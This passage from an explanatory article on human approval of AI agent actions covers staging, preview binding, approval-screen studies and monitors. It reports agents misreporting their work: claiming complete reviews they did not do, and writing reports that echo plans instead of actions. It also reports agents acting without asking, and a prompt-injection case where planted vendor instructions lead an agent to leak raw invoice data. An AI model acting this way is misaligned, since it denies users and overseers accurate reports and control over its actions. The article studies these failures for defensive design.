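| Tasks completed | 99% | 98% | 100% | 96% | 75% |

YoloFS reduced permission requests from 0.9 to 0.4 per task without lowering the success rate. Most of the reduction came from work inside the project, where YoloFS doesn't need to request permission because the user can still discard the changes. Outside the project, it requested permission almost as often as Claude Code alone, but for a path instead of a command.

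Codex also averaged 0.4. It runs commands in a sandbox first and asks only if the sandbox blocks them. But its requests are less informative. In the 11 tasks with hidden damage, Codex asked to run the commands outside the sandbox and showed the commands but not their effects.

These figures leave out the review at the end of a session, because the researchers counted only requests that the agent had to wait for. For a single file operation, adding one review would more than cancel the reduction in requests. In a session with hundreds of operations, one review could replace many requests if the user reads it carefully, which this experiment couldn't test. The baseline was also a version of Claude Code that asked about most shell commands, so people who now use its automated check may see a smaller reduction.

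Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS was as fast as an ordinary filesystem until the end, when it took an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

### What staging can't hold back

YoloFS stages changes to files, but many of the worst accidents involve something else. When `setup.py` empties a shared database on another machine, the local files show only that the script installed some packages. The request that deleted PocketOS's database would have left no trace in a staged copy either. A user who treated the list of changed files as a complete record of the session would be falsely reassured.

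YoloFS also can't control where a program sends a secret once the user has allowed the program to read it. It can ask before a program reads a password file, but an agent sometimes needs the password for legitimate work.

A draft message can serve partly as a staged copy. The harness holds the finished message, shows the approver its exact text and recipients, and sends it only after approval. The approver still can't see how many people a mailing list reaches unless the mail service reports it, and no preview can show what the readers will do. A delay before an action becomes final, like the one Railway added after the PocketOS accident, gives people another chance to cancel. The Cordon system applies a similar idea to a whole task.

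An agent can't use the result of an action that is still being held back. For example, it can't stage a flight booking and then use the confirmation number to arrange a transfer, because the number doesn't exist until the airline accepts the booking. In such tasks, the harness can preview the work up to the first action that affects an outside system, and then someone has to decide whether to go ahead.

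### When the world changes after the preview

An approver may respond minutes or hours after the preview, and by then the same command may have a different effect. HashiCorp warns about this for unsaved Terraform plans and recommends rechecking the final plan before applying it.

The solution is to tie execution to the preview, so that the system either makes the changes the approver saw or refuses. Terraform can save a plan to a file and later make only the changes listed in that file. It also keeps a record of the infrastructure it manages, with a serial number that increases each time it saves a new version. According to an answer to the forum post *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, the saved plan includes this number, and Terraform rejects the plan if the number has since changed.

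This check looks at Terraform's record, not the infrastructure. If a colleague has changed a server by hand, the number stays the same and the old plan still passes. A new plan is more likely to reveal the change. According to IBM's *New Feature: "Objects have changed outside of Terraform"*, plans since version 0.15.4 report such changes, which Terraform previously added to its record silently.

Terraform applies a saved plan without a confirmation prompt. If an agent could replace the plan file after the approver had read it, the approval would cover changes that nobody had seen. The harness should store the file where the agent can't change it. Ideally, the agent shouldn't be able to read the file either, because HashiCorp warns that plan files contain secrets in plain text, even those that Terraform hides on screen.

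The deletion of 12 test customers needs similar protection. Suppose a colleague adds a thirteenth while the approver is looking at the list. If the harness simply runs the approved command, it deletes all 13. It can avoid this in several ways:

- It can leave the transaction open while the approver decides, and then commit it. This deletes exactly the 12 customers in the preview. But anyone else who needs to change one of those records has to wait, and PostgreSQL advises against leaving transactions open and idle.
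- It can run the deletion again in a new transaction and check that it removes the same 12 customers. If so, it commits. Otherwise it rolls back and asks again.
- It can replace the condition in the command with the 12 customers' identifiers, so that the command can't match anyone else.

Version numbers protect against changes to the records themselves, which a list of identifiers can't detect, for example if a colleague has turned one of the test customers into a real one. Each Kubernetes object has a version number. When a client sends an update with the version it saw, the server rejects the update if the object has since changed. PostgreSQL's Repeatable Read mode offers a similar check, but only for changes made since the current transaction began. If the preview ran in an earlier transaction, the check misses changes made between the two, while the approver was reading.

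With YoloFS, a commit installs the files the user reviewed instead of running the command again, so the command can't produce a different result. But if the user edits the original file while the agent is working on a staged copy, the commit procedure that Zhong and colleagues describe would replace the original with the agent's version. They leave conflicts between concurrent sessions to other systems.

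These checks can also be too strict. A busy database changes every second, and a harness that requests approval again after each change would bring back approval fatigue. Wang's test is useful here too, since the harness needs to request approval again only if a change could alter the right decision. It would need to do so for a thirteenth customer, but not for an unrelated order from someone else.

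### Where people want previews

Developers can't build exact previews for every tool at once, so it helps to know where users want them most. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The tasks were finding a payment deadline, comparing internship offers, planning a schedule, checking an assignment before submission, and drafting and sending an email to a professor.

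After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. All 20 objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wrote that they had wanted a preview. One of them acknowledged telling the agent to send it but still expected a chance to review the text. At the end of the study, 15 of the 20 asked for better previews before actions, and 13 asked for stronger confirmation prompts.

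High stakes alone didn't produce this reaction. Submitting the wrong assignment could hurt a student's grade, but the agent only recommended a file, and students could check it themselves. Pochampally and colleagues suspect the decisive difference was that the email reached another person and nobody could take it back, though they acknowledge that the two tasks differed in other ways too. The email also got the lowest success rating (3.70, compared with at least 4.30 for the others), so some students may have wanted a preview because they disliked the result.

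Even small unannounced changes bothered some participants. Eight of the 20 were surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a file. Interrupting them before each change would probably annoy them more. Pochampally and colleagues suggest a running log of file activity for such changes.

People also want to see how far a change will spread. *Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies edits to documents, such as a game's design or an AI agent's notes about its user, in which one new fact can contradict many old ones. In a novel, for example, moving a lunch to the evening might contradict a scene hundreds of pages later. Before the AI rewrites anything, the paper's tool can highlight the passages that a new fact affects.

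Twelve people tried the tool. Half of them first looked at the conflicts without letting the AI revise the text, then resolved them one at a time, although they could have had the AI revise everything at once. Participants didn't report a significantly higher workload than with ChatGPT Canvas, a more automated editor, but a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

Both studies examined what people prefer and did not measure how many harmful actions a preview would have stopped. Someone who asks for previews may still stop reading them after seeing dozens.

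## Writing the approval request

Once software has worked out an action's effects, someone has to decide which ones to show the approver, in what order, and who should describe them.

### One command, four requests

In an example from Wu and colleagues, the command `make clean && make` deletes old build files in one workspace but deletes the source code and the repository's history in another. The table gives four versions of the approval request for running it in the second workspace, with an invented folder name and file count.

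| What the request includes | What the approver reads |
|---|---|
| Command and the agent's short description | Clean and rebuild the project: `make clean && make` |
| Exact arguments | `make clean && make`, run in `/home/ana/parser` with the project's own `Makefile` |
| Effects | Permanently deletes 214 source files in `src/` and the repository's history in `.git/`. The build then fails. |
| Effects next to the user's request | You asked: "Remove the old build files and recompile." This command would permanently delete 214 source files and the repository's history. It would leave the old build files in place, and the build would fail. |

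Adding the exact arguments shows the approver which folder the command runs in, but little else. It would help far more with an email tool, whose arguments include the recipient and the text. Here the danger is in the contents of the build file, and the arguments give only its name. In the forum post *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, a Cursor user asks for a button that explains each part of a command, the order of the steps, the agent's purpose and the expected outcome. That would make a long chain of shell commands easier to follow. But to explain `make clean` accurately, the explainer must know what "clean" does in this project.

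An approver who knows the project would probably stop at the third version. Someone less familiar with it, or returning to the screen after an hour, might wonder whether the user wanted `src/` deleted. The fourth version makes that clear and shows that the command wouldn't do its intended job. In the harmless workspace, the same request would state that the command deletes and recreates the files in `build/`.

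Wu and colleagues tested how much difference such facts make to an automated approver. They wrote 102 tasks in which a routine command runs a tool with hidden destructive code, and paired each with a harmless twin that had the same request and command. Their approver, a language model, saw the user's task and a short report of what the command had done in a trial run. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and the approver blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins. With six existing systems, most of which judge the text of the request or command, harm occurred in 35.3% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks.

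Approvers that relied on text tended to block both dangerous commands and their harmless counterparts. Showing approvers a model's prediction of a command's effects reduced harm but not the number of harmless commands blocked, while showing them the observed effects reduced both. This is good evidence that the effects and the user's request contain the information an approver needs, but it doesn't show that a busy person would read them.

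### When every step is allowed but the result is not

Describing one command's effects may still not be enough. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

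The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. An approver who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it. But sending the file is forbidden because of what the agent put in it several steps earlier.

The researchers designed an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. Behind it, a monitor records the tool calls that the agent really makes and never uses the agent's own account of them. It also keeps a record of where each file came from. Write *L*(*z*) for the recorded origins of a file *z*. When the agent creates a new file *z′* from the inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the monitor makes sure that

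*L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ).

The new file inherits the origins of everything that went into it. If the agent copies `report.csv` to `final.csv`, the copy still has the raw invoices among its origins. The rule is deliberately cautious because the monitor doesn't check whether each input ended up in the new file.

In the invoice case, the file's origin alone can't show whether the agent broke the restriction, because a file that really contains only totals also comes from the raw invoices. The monitor also records operations, including the agent's selection of raw rows. Before the agent takes an action with outside consequences, the monitor checks how the file was made against the user's restriction and classifies the action as allowed, a violation, or unknown if the record has gaps.

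The screen follows four design principles:

- Restate what the user wanted. The restriction appears first, in the user's exact words.
- Show the exact action. The tool, the file and the recipient come from the monitor's record, not from the agent's paraphrase.
- Combine the consequences. One statement above the buttons joins the pending action to the earlier steps that matter. For the invoices, it begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows."
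- Keep every claim checkable. The approver can open the recorded events behind the statement, and the screen shows any gaps in the evidence.

The screen doesn't label the action a violation, even when the monitor has classified it as one. The approver has to compare the statement with the restriction.

### More information, better organized

To test the design, Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens and collected 960 decisions. The first was the conventional screen discussed earlier, which gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, and the third also added the user's restriction and a complete chronological log of earlier events. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organized them by the four principles.

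| Screen | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension questions correct | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Approvals of legitimate requests fell by about 6 percentage points from the top of the table to the bottom, while approvals of unsafe requests fell by about 31. So people got better at telling the two apart, not just more likely to refuse.

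Most of the improvement came from adding information. The unsafe approval rate was 22.5 points lower with the log than with the conventional screen, and another 8.3 points lower with the ledger. After the researchers adjusted for task type, task length and request order, the difference between the ledger and the log was −7.9 points, with a 95% interval from −19.7 to 3.8. The ledger may therefore have prevented a fifth of the harmful actions, or it may have been slightly worse than the log. The differences between the two in legitimate approvals and comprehension are just as uncertain. The ledger's clearest advantage over the log was speed, though the interval for that difference only just excludes zero.

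The ledger made no difference in the hardest cases, where a violation depended on several intermediate steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these harmful requests with either screen. The researchers suspect that one sentence is too short to explain so many steps, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

Half the requests were malicious, so people had more reason to read closely than they would in ordinary use, where approval fatigue could erase much of the gain. The volunteers were also unpaid and came from social media, and there were only 20 per screen.

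At 33 seconds each, the approver would spend almost four hours a day reviewing the 400 actions in the earlier example, but only about 22 minutes reviewing the 40 that the agent's harness selects by their effects. Detailed requests are therefore practical only if another mechanism, such as the harness's selection, keeps their number low.

### Who writes the summary

The ledger's central statement can come from the agent, from another model, or from software that records or tests what the action does. The agent is the easiest source to use, and it usually writes the short description in today's approval requests. However, several studies of the reports that agents write after finishing their work give reasons to be cautious about relying on the agent's account.

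In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 recent models to review sets of files that easily fitted into their context. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

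Reports of real work also leave out most of what agents do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with the logs of 5,851 coding sessions and found that a message mentioned about one action in eleven. Much of this omission is sensible, since few users want a list of every file an agent has read. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work, so a user who had approved the plan would be wrongly reassured.

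Users notice the problem too. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) is a taxonomy of user-reported failures, 10.3% of which involve an agent misreporting what it had done.

All three studies concern reports written after the work. An agent writes an approval request before it acts, so the description can also be wrong because the agent doesn't know what the command will do.

Software that records events makes different mistakes. In a separate test with 120 harmful actions, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 107, missed 7 and classified 6 as unknown. It also raised 5 false alarms on 120 harmless actions. When part of the event record was missing, it detected 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 69 with the full record. The volunteers never faced these errors, because every statement they read was correct.

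It seems best to take each line of the request from the source that knows most about it, and to label the agent's contribution as the agent's. For the build command, the result could look like this:

| Line of the request | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What the user asked for | The user's own words | "Remove the old build files and recompile." |
| What will happen | A trial run on a copy | Deletes 214 source files and the repository's history. Leaves the old build files in place. The build fails. |
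| Whether anyone can undo it | The harness or the service | No. There is no other copy of the history. |
| What remains unknown | The harness | The trial run had no network access. |
| The agent's reason | The agent, labeled as such | The agent's explanation: "Clean and rebuild the project" |
| The exact command | The harness | `make clean && make` in `/home/ana/parser` |

The order matters because many approvers will read only the first two lines. The command comes last because it's the least informative for most people, but an expert may want to check it. The action that runs can differ from the one displayed, so the harness must bind each approval to the exact action shown and ask again if that action changes.

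### Faster checking, more misplaced confidence

Even a carefully organized summary can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants checked the work of an agent that uses a web browser to answer questions and run errands.

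In the first study, participants worked with the agent's ordinary display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. Another participant believed a log that showed three items in a shopping cart when the cart contained two.

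The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the ranking is tentative. The flowchart may have done worst because it shows a sensible sequence of steps even if the agent carried out one of them badly. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable.

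For the last study, the researchers built the checklist into the full display and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the new interface, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 73% to 77%.

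The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with the old interface and 11 of 24 with the new one. Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface because participants rejected fewer correct answers. But their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. With only 11 such judgments per interface, the size of this rise is very uncertain. It is still a warning for designers of approval screens, because people have less reason to recheck a wrong answer if they feel surer about it.

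Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements made some of the agent's errors more convincing in the new display than in the old one. The marks were based on the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as complete still got a check mark.

This is a good reason for an approval screen not to certify that an action matches the user's request. The software can show the request beside the effects, as the ledger does, and let the approver compare them. It could also warn about an apparent mismatch. A false warning wastes some time and patience, but it is less harmful than a false check mark, which can persuade someone to approve an action they should have stopped. But approvers may come to treat the absence of a warning as a check mark, so the screen still needs to show what the software couldn't determine.

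### Current products and design guidance

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The commercial agents tended either to ask the user very often or to let a language model decide, with little explanation and few ways to control it.

Sometimes the screen misled users about who was deciding. Under the "Needs approval" setting, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, and a technical record showed that it had marked the call as not requiring approval. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, a user who had let a session read or delete files in a folder could not withdraw that permission within the app. The products may have changed since, but the findings show that an approval request should also include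 how long the permission lasts and how to withdraw it.

*User authorized actions* (2025), part of Amazon's Cloudscape interface design system, recommends that more serious actions take more effort to approve. For a routine tool call, the user chooses from a menu how long the permission lasts. A single consequential action requires an explicit decision, and an irreversible one may also require the user to type a confirmation phrase.

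Its examples are much better than the `npm test` request at the start. A request to deploy software lists the service, the version and the production environment, and adds "You can roll back to the current version for 24 hours." A request to delete three databases lists all three and includes warnings that their backups will be deleted too and that other services still use two of them. A request like this would have given PocketOS's founder both of the facts he lacked before he lost his production database.

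Designers shouldn't preselect the approve button for a risky action, because a stray press of Enter could approve it. If nobody answers, the request should expire and the agent should report that nothing happened. The conversation should record the user's decision.

The guidance is weaker on where the descriptions come from. Its example description for `npm test` includes the assurance "No files are modified and nothing is published." But the command runs whatever test script the project defines, so its name alone isn't enough to establish this. The guidance also permits an "Always allow" option for commands, which would extend the same assurance to later versions of the script.

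Microsoft's *Pattern 16A* gives similar but more general advice. It recommends that designers describe consequences as specifically as possible before the user acts, in words or with a preview, and interrupt the user only when the stakes are high. It also warns about vague or misleading descriptions. The pattern is mainly about how a user's choices affect an AI system's later behavior, so it only partly applies to an agent's actions in the world.

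Neither company's guidance includes data on how many harmful actions people approve when designers follow it. Typed confirmation especially needs testing, because people can type a phrase out of habit, just as they click through warnings.

### More answers than yes and no

An approver may want part of what the agent proposes. When the browsing agent in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study asked for approval, four of the 12 participants wanted to suggest an alternative instead of accepting or rejecting the action. LangChain makes software for building agents, and its documentation page *Human in the loop* lists four answers that a developer can let a person give: approve the action, edit it before it runs, reject it with feedback, or reply directly if the agent has asked a question.

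Editing would suit the invoice case, where the approver could replace `report.csv` with a file of totals and let the agent continue. But an edited action can have new effects, so the harness should work them out again before running it. For example, changing `make clean && make` to `make clean` removes the harmless build step and keeps the step that deletes files.

People who can't write a better command themselves are safer rejecting the request with a reason. Without a reason, the agent has to guess whether the user objected to the goal or the method. In Wu and colleagues' system, a blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction not to attempt the same operation in a different form. For the build command, a useful reason would be "Delete only the `build` folder, and keep `src` and `.git`."

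LangChain's system requires a separate decision for each paused action, and Amazon's guidance shows several requests one at a time. This prevents a careless "approve all", but it also hides what the actions would do together. If an agent wants to copy the invoice rows and then send the file, the approver needs to see both steps in one request.

### Testing a new design

Designers can test a new approval screen with planted requests, as described earlier. They should compare it with a screen that presents the same facts in a different layout, as Hossain and colleagues did. Otherwise they won't know whether the new layout helped or people just had more information.

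1. Make harmful requests rare. Of the 355,942 tool calls that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, 0.3% matched a pattern for irreversible commands, and most of those were probably wanted. A test at that rate would take far too long, so it is more practical to plant one or two harmful requests among about 100. Giving some groups more of them would show how quickly performance falls as they become rarer.
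2. Run sessions long enough to reveal approval fatigue. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers answered only 12 requests each. At 33 seconds per decision, 100 requests take about 55 minutes.
3. Measure both approval rates, and decide beforehand how large a fall in legitimate approvals is acceptable. Hossain and colleagues considered a margin of five percentage points, but their results were too uncertain to show that the ledger stayed within it.
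4. Check comprehension, including who would be affected and whether anyone could undo the action. These questions teach people to read more carefully, so they should come at the end of the session or go to a separate group.
5. Include deliberately wrong summaries. Some should leave out an effect, some should name the wrong target, and some should report harm that won't occur. The evidence on the screen must contradict each of them, so that a person who checks it can find the error.

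Confidence ratings are worth collecting to see whether people feel surest when they are wrong, but they can't replace the approval rates. Records of clicks and eye movements can't either, because Dissanayake and colleagues concluded from their interviews that no single behavior reliably indicates careful review. A reputation for careful work is also not enough. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved some kinds of action without a close look.

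The test also needs many more people than the existing studies had. If the true unsafe approval rates were 32.5% for the log and 24.2% for the ledger, a study would need about 460 harmful requests per screen, each answered by a different person, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hossain and colleagues had 120 per screen, answered by 20 people.

Whether the new screen is worth using could depend on how often its summaries are wrong. Suppose people approve 24.2% of harmful actions when the ledger's statement is correct, but 90% when it wrongly makes the action look harmless. The 90% is an assumption because nobody has measured that rate. If the monitor misses 5.8% of harmful actions, as it did in the researchers' test, the overall unsafe approval rate would rise to about 28%, erasing almost half of the ledger's advantage over the plain log. If it misses more than about one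 in eight, the log would be safer.
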